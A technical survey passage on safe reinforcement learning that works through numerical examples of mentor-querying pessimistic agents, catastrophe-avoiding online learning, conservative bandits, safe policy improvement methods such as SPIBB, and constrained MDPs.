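2. For each policy, it finds the lowest value among these models. It then picks the policy for which this lowest value is highest. Value here means expected discounted reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.
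3. To decide whether to ask, it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random and computes how well that mentor would do in that world.
4. If the result exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, the mentor acts. The mentor also acts if the pessimistic value is zero. Otherwise the agent follows its pessimistic policy.

To apply this to the two doors, we change the bad room's reward to 0.01, because the theory assumes that the rewards the agent actually receives stay above some positive number. The agent believes the good door is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Independently of that, it is unsure whether the mentor opens the left door 10% of the time or the right door 10% of the time.

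At β = 0.95 the agent considers both worlds. Each door is disastrous in one of them, so its pessimistic plan is to wait, which is worth 0.5. The agent also draws a world and a mentor at random. In half of these draws, the mentor opens the good door for that world, and following the mentor would be worth 0.55. If the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, as in Cohen and Hutter's example, it is smaller than this advantage of 0.05 in 2.5% of cases. The agent therefore asks in 1.25% of steps. It needs ten queries on average before it sees a door open, so it waits for about 800 steps. After that it knows which world it is in, opens the good door by itself and never asks again.

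The agent's regret against the best policy is about 400, compared with 4.5 for the learner that asked in every step. But unlike that learner, this agent didn't know that the mentor was safe. The agent also has to be pessimistic enough. At β = 0.4, a single one of the two worlds would cover enough of its belief, and the agent would open a door on a guess.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent asking the mentor tends to zero, and that in the long run the value of the agent's policy is at least as high as the mentor's. This comparison is lenient because the mentor takes over from whatever state the agent has reached.

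A separate theorem covers traps by showing that, for any event that has not yet happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to cause it. The proof constructs a copy of the true world in which all rewards drop to zero as soon as the event occurs. Until then the copy behaves exactly like the true world, so data gathered before the event cannot rule it out. If the copy is among the models the agent considers, the pessimistic value of causing the event is zero. The agent then prefers another action or, if every action looks equally bad, asks the mentor.

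The theorem's main attraction is that the designers don't need to know how to describe the event. If the mentor never causes a certain disaster, the agent probably won't either. The designers only need a class of world-models rich enough to contain the copy, so the event can't be too hard to compute.

The less probable the agent initially considers the copy, the more pessimistic it must be. The chance that the agent causes the event is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the copy's initial probability. For w = 0.001, the bound is uninformative at β = 0.95 because it exceeds 1, and a limit of 1% requires β = 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, which would raise the probability the agent assigns to the true world before it takes over.

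High pessimism can also limit the agent to actions that the mentor would take. As β approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever takes an action the mentor would never take tends to zero, provided that a computer can check for such actions within the same limits. With a mentor who always waits, the agent would therefore probably stay in the waiting room. The agent can still improve on a mentor by choosing the better of the mentor's actions more often. If the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and the reward is 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever β is.

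None of these results gives a rate, so the agent could take arbitrarily long to catch up with the mentor. The agent is also intractable to compute except with very simple sets of models. Cohen and Hutter say that traps make regret bounds impossible in general environments. This is true of regret against the best policy but not of regret against the mentor, because an agent that always asks has none. Keeping this regret small while asking less and less often is harder.

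### One catastrophe is enough

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies this problem without Bayesian beliefs, starting with safety alone. In each round, the learner sees an input of n numbers and either picks an action or asks the mentor, who follows a fixed policy. The payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of all payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run. The learner never sees the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers.

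A small average loss isn't enough here, because a 99.9% chance of safety in each round gives only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. Regret is therefore the mentor's chance of surviving the whole run minus the learner's, and it should tend to zero as the run gets longer.

The learner may never see the same input twice, so it needs to use the mentor's answer for one input on others. The paper makes this possible with an assumption it calls local generalization. If the learner faces input x and uses the action that the mentor chose for another input, x′, the payoff differs from that of the mentor's choice for x by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some constant L. The learner doesn't need to know L.

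Without such an assumption, the payoff could be 1 for the mentor's exact action and 0 for any other. A single wrong guess would then be catastrophic, so the learner would have to imitate the mentor perfectly. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible even when the mentor's policy comes from a fairly simple class and inputs are random.

Local generalization isn't sufficient either. Suppose inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, a range divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, either of two actions may be the safe one, and the other carries a risk that averages 1 in 40,000 for L = 1. In a million rounds, a learner that asks 1,000 times has no information about at least 9,000 sections. It picks the risky action in about 450,000 rounds, and its chance of surviving them all is roughly 1 in 80,000. The mentor always survives. In general, the worst-case regret of any algorithm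 that makes a sublinear number of queries tends to 1, its highest possible value.

The mentor in this construction follows a policy that becomes more complicated as the run gets longer. Plaut and colleagues exclude this by assuming that the policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary prediction problems. One version of the assumption requires a finite Littlestone dimension d, which means that a learner told the right answer after every round can limit itself to d mistakes, even if an adversary chooses the inputs. The other requires a finite VC dimension, a more common and less demanding measure of complexity, but the inputs must then be random and not too concentrated in any small region.

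The algorithm combines a standard prediction method with a test for unfamiliar inputs:

1. It replaces the class with a finite set of policies that approximates it, and gives each policy the same weight.
2. In a small fraction of rounds, chosen at random, it asks the mentor and reduces the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
3. In the other rounds, it draws a policy according to the weights and notes which action that policy proposes.
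4. It searches its stored answers for the nearest input for which the mentor chose this same action. If that input is further away than a threshold, the learner asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the distance test limits the harm from each one. The regret is then of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), up to logarithms. With one feature and a million rounds, ignoring constants, the regret is about 0.01 and the agent makes about 100,000 queries, or one every ten rounds on average.

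### From single rounds to a whole life

Plaut and colleagues ended the 2024 paper by asking whether a learner could also earn high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions and no restarts, while keeping both regret and queries sublinear. In their 2025 paper, they show that it can, even with infinitely many states. Regret is measured by the strict standard, against the mentor run separately from the same starting state.

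Local generalization now applies to transitions. If the learner uses the mentor's action from state s′ in another state s, the probability of any set of next states may change by at most L times the distance between s and s′. Suppose there are two waiting rooms, and the good door is on the left in one and on the right in the other. Using the mentor's choice from one room in the other would certainly lead to the wrong place, so the probability would change by 1. The assumption therefore requires the rooms to be at least 1/L apart, which means that similar states can differ in many ways but must agree on which action is fatal.

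Plaut and colleagues argue that this depends on how one describes a state. In their example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray normally mean a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a description that recorded only size would violate the assumption, but a better description would place the two cases far apart.

The algorithm has the same structure as before, and the proof multiplies three quantities. With one feature, L = 1 and a million steps, and ignoring constants, logarithms and the complexity of the class, the learner makes about 32 mistakes in predicting the mentor. Because of the distance test, each mistake changes what happens next with a probability of at most 0.001, so the probability that any of them does is at most about 0.032. Such a change can lose at most the reward of the whole run, which is a million. The regret to the mentor is therefore at most about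 32,000.

When traps exist, the total probability of a fatal step must shrink as the run gets longer, because the loss from that step grows with the length of the run. An average risk that tends to zero is therefore not enough.

In general, both the regret and the number of queries are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The exponent is always below 1, but it gets close to 1 quickly as the number of features grows. For a million steps and with the same omissions, the bounds are:

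| Features | Distance at which a state counts as unfamiliar | Limit on regret, and on queries | Share of all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 316,000 | 32% |
| 10 | 0.28 | 534,000 | 53% |

With ten features, the share of steps on which the learner asks the mentor falls to 10% only after 10²² steps. The learner needs this many queries because it must collect answers across the whole state space before new states look familiar. Plaut and colleagues call the bounds "only barely sublinear" when there are many features, and suggest giving the learner recorded mentor decisions at the start.

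By their account, only Kosoy's paper and a 2019 paper by Maillard and colleagues had previously used outside help to bound regret on reward in MDPs with traps. Both assume finitely many states, so a learner that runs long enough can ask about every state.

The more general result comes with a lower target. Kosoy's learner approaches the best policy because its mentor sometimes takes an optimal action and the learner works out which action that is. Plaut and colleagues' learner uses no rewards, so it can only imitate the mentor. If the mentor always stays in the waiting room, the learner soon stays there too, without asking.

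The learner must also recognise every unfamiliar state it meets. The theorem assumes that the learner measures distances between states perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector for unfamiliar situations. No such detector exists, and a learner that mistook a room with swapped doors for one it already knew would open the bad door without asking the mentor.

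## How much rests on the baseline

So far, the learner has usually been given the baseline's expected reward at the start. A company that redesigned its page last month can't supply that figure, so its learner has to estimate it while experimenting.

### Estimating the baseline's reward

Wu and colleagues need only a small change to Conservative UCB. The learner keeps upper and lower confidence bounds for the baseline, as it does for every other arm. Suppose that N of the first t rounds are baseline rounds, where t includes the round the learner is about to play. The constraint then says how much the experiments must earn between them:

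total mean reward of the experiments ≥ ((1 − α)t − N)μ0.

The learner uses the lower bounds of the other arms on the left side of the constraint and the baseline's upper bound on the right. At α = 0.1, if at least 90% of the rounds are baseline rounds, the right side is zero or negative and the constraint holds whatever μ0 is. The first experiments therefore still come in rounds 10 and 20. Not knowing μ0 matters only once the learner explores more than a tenth of the time. If 600 of 1,000 rounds are baseline rounds, the other 400 must earn at least 300μ0 in total, which is 150 if the learner knows that μ0 is 0.5 and 165 if it knows only that μ0 is at most 0.55.

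One constant in the regret bound rises from 6 to 7, and the baseline becomes another arm that the learner has to rule out. For the five arms over a million rounds at α = 0.1, the bound rises from about 8,400 to about 10,600. The increase is small because the learner plays the baseline when in doubt, and each of those plays is also an observation of μ0.

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* extends the method to linear rewards with an algorithm called CLUCB2. In a baseline round, the learner and the comparator earn the same unknown reward, so the round adds α times that reward to the budget. CLUCB2 adds the lowest plausible value of these contributions to the lowest plausible total reward from its experiments. It then compares the sum with (1 − α) times the most the baseline could plausibly have earned in the experimental rounds. It still needs to be given a positive lower limit r on the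 baseline's reward per round in advance.

Here regret grows with T at the same rate as before, but the bound on the number of baseline rounds can increase by more than a constant factor. It is now of order d²/(αr)², compared with d²/(αr(αr + Δ)) for CLUCB, and the ratio of these expressions is 1 + Δ/(αr). For r = 0.5 and a baseline gap of Δ = 0.1, the ratio is 3 at α = 0.1 and 21 at α = 0.01. Both expressions come from upper bounds, so the actual numbers of baseline rounds may differ by less.

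In an MDP, if CUCRL2 isn't given the baseline's gain and bias, it uses the lowest gain the data allow to value the phases in which it ran the baseline, and the highest to compute what the baseline would have earned. Garcelon and colleagues call this "very pessimistic". In the shop, the baseline's true gain is 0.565. If the learner knows it to within e, a baseline step adds to the budget only when 0.565 − e exceeds 0.9 × (0.565 + e), so e must be below 0.03. Until e is that small, even baseline steps seem to use up budget.

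When StepMix has to learn its baseline policy from logged data, Li and colleagues halve the safety margin κ in their regret bound, which roughly quadruples the part that grows with 1/κ².

### When the stated value is wrong

Suppose the manager tells the learner that the baseline earns μ0 − ε. The learner then keeps its average above (1 − α)(μ0 − ε), so the fraction of the baseline's true reward that it may lose is

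α + (1 − α)ε/μ0.

If the baseline's true mean reward is μ0 = 0.5 but is underestimated by ε = 0.05, a manager who sets α = 0.1 to risk 10% of revenue is risking 19%. The same error loosens stricter constraints more. At α = 0.01, it raises the limit from 1% to 10.9%.

Conservative UCB gets close to these limits only when it has almost stopped playing the baseline. It also undervalues each baseline round it plays by 0.05, which partly offsets the error. The limit in the first example is 14% if half of all rounds are baseline rounds, and the intended 10% if 90% are.

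Overestimating the baseline is safe but can prevent learning. If the manager states 0.55 instead of 0.5, a learner that no longer plays the baseline is allowed to lose only 1% of the baseline's true reward instead of 10%. If the manager states 0.61, the baseline seems better than the best arm, whose mean is 0.6. Conservative UCB treats the stated value as exact, so it eventually rules out every alternative and stays with the baseline. Its regret then grows by 0.1 per round.

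A learner that counts the rewards it actually receives, as in the method of Du and colleagues, gets stuck even sooner. If the baseline's stated value is 0.56, the learner must earn 0.504 per round, but the baseline earns only 0.5, so the budget shrinks even when the learner plays the baseline.

Errors of this size shouldn't come from a lack of data. About 400 recorded rounds with yes-or-no rewards are enough to estimate μ0 to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If an estimate from a long record is off by more than that, conditions have probably changed. A learner that estimates μ0 as it runs has the same problem if it gives old rounds as much weight as new ones.

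### What a safe record proves

Checking that the baseline doesn't cause disasters is much harder. The evidence is usually a record with no accidents. Suppose the baseline has run for 10,000 steps without an accident, and each step has the same independent chance p of one. The chance of such a record is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000, so we can say with 95% confidence that the accident rate is no higher than that. But a rate at that limit would still mean about 30 accidents in the next 100,000 steps, and if the accident is a trap, the agent can't recover from even the first one. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million steps without an accident.

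Even this calculation overstates how much a clean record shows. If 1,000 companies ran baselines with an accident rate of 3 in 10,000, about 50 of them would have no accidents in 10,000 steps, and those 50 would be the ones offering their baselines as trusted. The steps also may not be independent. For example, 10,000 steps in one summer provide little evidence about winter.

The record also covers only the actions the baseline took and the states it visited. For linear rewards, *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* notes that baseline data may reveal the weights only in "a limited subspace". Suppose the baseline always plays an action with features (0.5, 0.5) and earns 0.5. The record shows that the two weights sum to 1, but an action with features (1, 0) could still earn anything from 0 to 1.

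The guarantee means little when the baseline is poor. If the baseline earns 0.05 and the best arm 0.6, a learner at α = 0.1 can earn 0.045 per round forever and still satisfy the constraint, although this is only 7.5% of what the best arm earns. The constraint also increases regret more, because each baseline round adds only 0.005 to the budget. For five arms and ignoring constants, the lower bound of Yang and colleagues gives an added regret of about 990, compared with 67 for the baseline that earns 0.5. If the baseline earns nothing, every policy with non-negative rewards satisfies the constraint.

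### Improving on the baseline without experiments

A cautious company might prefer to compute a better policy from the records it already has, without experimenting at all. In this approach, called safe policy improvement, the learner receives a fixed set of records and must return a policy that, with high probability, is no worse than the baseline, or only slightly worse.

The obvious method, estimating the MDP from the records and finding the best policy for that estimate, fails when the records contain few examples of an action. The action's estimated value may be far too high, and the learner will then choose it. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) explains that such errors can also spread, because the learner uses its estimates for some states to compute the values of others.

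The standard precaution is to consider every MDP that remains plausible and accept a new policy only if its worst possible value beats the baseline's best possible value. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) shows that this test can reject an obvious improvement. In its example, the new policy's first move adds 1 to the reward. Both policies then enter the same uncertain state, where they act identically and either gain 10 or lose 10. The new policy's worst result is −9 and the baseline's best is 10, so the new policy fails the test, although it earns 1 more than the baseline in either case.

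Petrik and colleagues therefore evaluate both policies in the same MDP. Their rule is to choose the policy π that maximises

the minimum over all plausible MDPs M of [value of π in M − value of the baseline in M].

The baseline scores zero under this rule, so the chosen policy scores at least zero. If the true MDP is among the plausible ones, the chosen policy is never worse than the baseline. Cheng's conservative bandit algorithm also relies on joint comparison.

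The best choice may be random. Suppose two MDPs are plausible, and the baseline earns 2 in the first and 1 in the second. One alternative earns 3 and 1, and another earns 2 and 2. Each improves on the baseline in only one MDP, but choosing between them with a fair coin improves on the baseline by 0.5 on average in both.

The chosen policy's loss relative to the best policy is never more than the baseline's. A second limit on this loss depends on the errors in the estimated transition probabilities, weighted by how often the best policy and the baseline encounter them, so errors that neither policy encounters don't count. If the estimated MDP is solved directly, the guarantee depends on the largest error anywhere, and the resulting policy may be worse than the baseline.

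Petrik and colleagues prove that their problem is NP-hard, so no fast general method is likely to exist. Their practical version assumes that the estimates are exact for every action the baseline takes, which makes the baseline's value a known number and the computation manageable. The assumption is reasonable if the baseline produced plenty of records, but if it is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds.

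The first test of the practical version used a model of customers on a website, with a baseline that ignored how satisfied the customers were. Averaged over 40 runs, the practical version reliably improved on the baseline. Its advantage over the other methods was largest when there were few samples, whereas solving the estimated MDP directly could give a policy much worse than the baseline. In a second test, the learner bought and sold energy with a battery whose physics was known, so only the price movements were uncertain. The baseline distinguished three price levels instead of ten. Over five runs, the practical version did best in most cases.

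### Copying the baseline where data are thin

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) introduced a simpler method, SPIBB, which counts how often each action occurs in each state in the records. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy takes that action in that state with exactly the baseline's probability. It gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those with enough data.

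Here is an example for one state, with a threshold of 10:

| Action | Baseline's probability | Times in records | Estimated value | SPIBB's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60 | 0.5 | 0% |
| B | 35% | 35 | 0.6 | 95% |
| C | 5% | 5 | 0.9 | 5% |

A learner without this rule would always take C, based on five observations. A variant of SPIBB lets the learner lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it. If C's estimated value were 0.2, the variant would drop C and always take B, while the original would keep C at 5%. The variant has no safety guarantee, although it usually did better in the experiments.

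For the original, Laroche and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value is at most ζ below the baseline's, where

ζ = (4V/(1 − γ)) √((2/n) ln(2SA·2^S/δ)) − the estimated improvement.

Here n is the threshold, V is the largest possible total reward and γ is the discount factor. For Laroche and colleagues' five-by-five grid, with four actions, γ = 0.95, V = 1 and δ = 0.05, a threshold of 10 gives a ζ of about 180, although no policy can lose more than 1. Reducing the first term to 0.1 requires a threshold of about 33 million. The guarantee explains why the method becomes safer as the threshold rises, but it doesn't justify the thresholds they used.

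The experiments are better evidence. In the grid, the baseline's value was 0.4 and the best policy's was 0.6. Laroche and colleagues repeated each test 100,000 times with new records and also averaged the worst 1% of runs. Solving the estimated MDP improved on the baseline on average but fairly often produced a disastrous policy, sometimes even with a lot of data, because the baseline took some actions very rarely. The SPIBB variant stayed above the baseline even in the worst 1% of runs. The original algorithm did slightly worse than the variant and fell a little below the baseline with the smallest datasets and low thresholds.

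In random MDPs with 50 states, the value of copying the baseline depended on how good it was. With a bad baseline, the ordinary method was safer and better on average, and SPIBB was too cautious when data were scarce. With a very good baseline, only the SPIBB algorithms were safe. Laroche and colleagues also tested a neural-network version of SPIBB on a simulated helicopter, using 10,000 to 30,000 recorded steps. Standard DQN did much worse than the baseline. The SPIBB version improved average performance, and with thresholds of 8 or more it also improved performance in the worst 10% of runs.

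Laroche and colleagues didn't test Petrik and colleagues' practical algorithm, which assumes that the estimates for the baseline's actions are exact. They object that if the baseline takes every action at least some of the time, this assumption removes all uncertainty and leaves the learner with the ordinary method.

SPIBB has the opposite limitation. If the baseline always takes the same action in each state, the records contain no alternatives, so SPIBB returns the baseline unchanged and, in the waiting room, would wait forever. Garcelon and colleagues point out more generally that improvement from records often requires a baseline that explores a good deal.

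*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces SPIBB's sharp threshold with limits that tighten as uncertainty grows, and reports better safety and higher average reward at a threshold of 10. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) describes how to use binary search to find the threshold for an acceptable loss and confidence level. Requiring enough data for every action in every state remains impractical. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the amount needed "substantial" and presents SPIBB as the practical alternative.

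Another approach tests whole policies. *SNPL* (2025) selects candidates that seem to satisfy several safety requirements and computes a corrected lower bound for each requirement. It adds random noise during selection so the choice depends less on chance patterns in the data. If no candidate passes every test, it returns the baseline.

Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, bring safe policy improvement back to learning by acting. In their theory, a learner improves steadily if each update stays within a defined neighbourhood of its current policy. On 57 Atari games, their algorithm matched or beat strong alternatives such as the widely used PPO. Each update is compared with the learner's latest policy instead of a fixed baseline. If each update were allowed a small loss ζ, as in SPIBB's guarantee, ten updates could leave the learner 10ζ below where it started.

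### Limiting how far the policy may move

A count threshold is weak protection against rare disasters. If an action has been recorded ten times without an accident, we can say with 95% confidence only that its accident rate is below about 26%. SPIBB with a threshold of 10 can still raise that action's probability from 1% to 100%.

A limit on how much the policy may change gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on estimated values. Suppose that, given what the learner observes during a run, no full sequence of choices is more than c times as likely under the new policy as under the baseline. The environment responds to the same choices with the same probabilities under both policies, so no complete history of choices and observations is more than c times as likely either. The probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of the histories in which it happens, so if the baseline enters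 a trap with probability p, the new policy does so with probability at most cp.

The learner doesn't need to know where the trap is. Suppose the baseline waits 90% of the time, opens the good door 9.9% of the time and opens the bad door 0.1% of the time. With c = 10, the learner can take each action at most ten times as often as the baseline does, so if it wrongly ranks the bad door first, it still opens it at most 1% of the time. If it ranks the good door second, it opens the good door the other 99% of the time. Without the limit, it would always open the bad door. Quantilizers work similarly. They rank the baseline's possible choices by estimated reward and pick at random from the best 1/c of them, weighted by the baseline's probabilities.

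The limit applies to good events too. If the baseline opens the good door 1% of the time, a learner with c = 10 can open it at most 10% of the time. The learner can't open it at all if the baseline never does.

It is also very strict when the learner changes its policy step by step, because the ratios multiply, as they do in importance sampling. To keep c at 10 over 1,000 steps with the same limit on every step, the learner can make an action at most about 0.23% more likely than before at any step.

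The bound still depends on p, which the company has to estimate from the baseline's record. If 10,000 independent runs were free of traps, p is at most about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. At c = 10, the bound for the new policy is then about 3 in 1,000 per run.

### Safety as a separate cost

So far, the baseline's reward has stood for everything the company wants to protect. A constrained MDP instead gives each step a reward and a separate cost, such as energy used or damage done. The learner must keep the expected cost of every episode below a limit while it looks for a policy with high reward.

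To explore at all, it needs a baseline whose expected cost is below the limit by some margin κ. Suppose an untested policy might exceed the limit by as much as u. If the learner chooses that policy with probability q and the baseline otherwise, it satisfies the limit on average when

q ≤ κ/(κ + u).

For u = 1, this lets the learner run the untested policy in one in three episodes at κ = 0.5, one in 11 at κ = 0.1 and one in 101 at κ = 0.01. If the baseline's cost is exactly at the limit, the learner can't run it at all.

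The regret bounds also grow as the margin κ shrinks. Li and colleagues list the bounds of two earlier algorithms that, with high probability, keep within the limit in every episode. Over K episodes, OptPess-LP (Liu and colleagues, 2021) has a regret of order √(H⁶S³AK)/κ, and DOPE (Bura and colleagues, 2022) reduces this to √(H⁶S²AK)/κ. Halving the margin doubles both bounds, and it then takes four times as many episodes to bring the bound on average regret per episode back to the same level.

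The next table applies these bounds to an MDP with five states, five actions and three steps per episode. It shows how many episodes must pass before each bound falls below 3K, the most any learner can lose. For comparison, the table includes StepMix, whose constraint is on the reward itself, at a baseline gap of 0.5. All figures omit constants and logarithms.

| Safety margin κ | OptPess-LP | DOPE | StepMix |
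|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200,000 | 40,000 | 3,200 |
| 0.1 | 5 million | 1 million | 19,000 |
| 0.01 | 500 million | 100 million | 1.2 million |

The factor 1/κ remains in the first two bounds however long the run is, as it does for the algorithm of Kitamura and colleagues. But StepMix's margin matters less as the run continues.

The margin is especially small when the limit is on the probability of a catastrophe. If the limit is one in 1,000 episodes, κ can't be more than 0.001, even for a perfectly safe baseline. With that margin, DOPE's bound becomes informative only after about 10 billion episodes.
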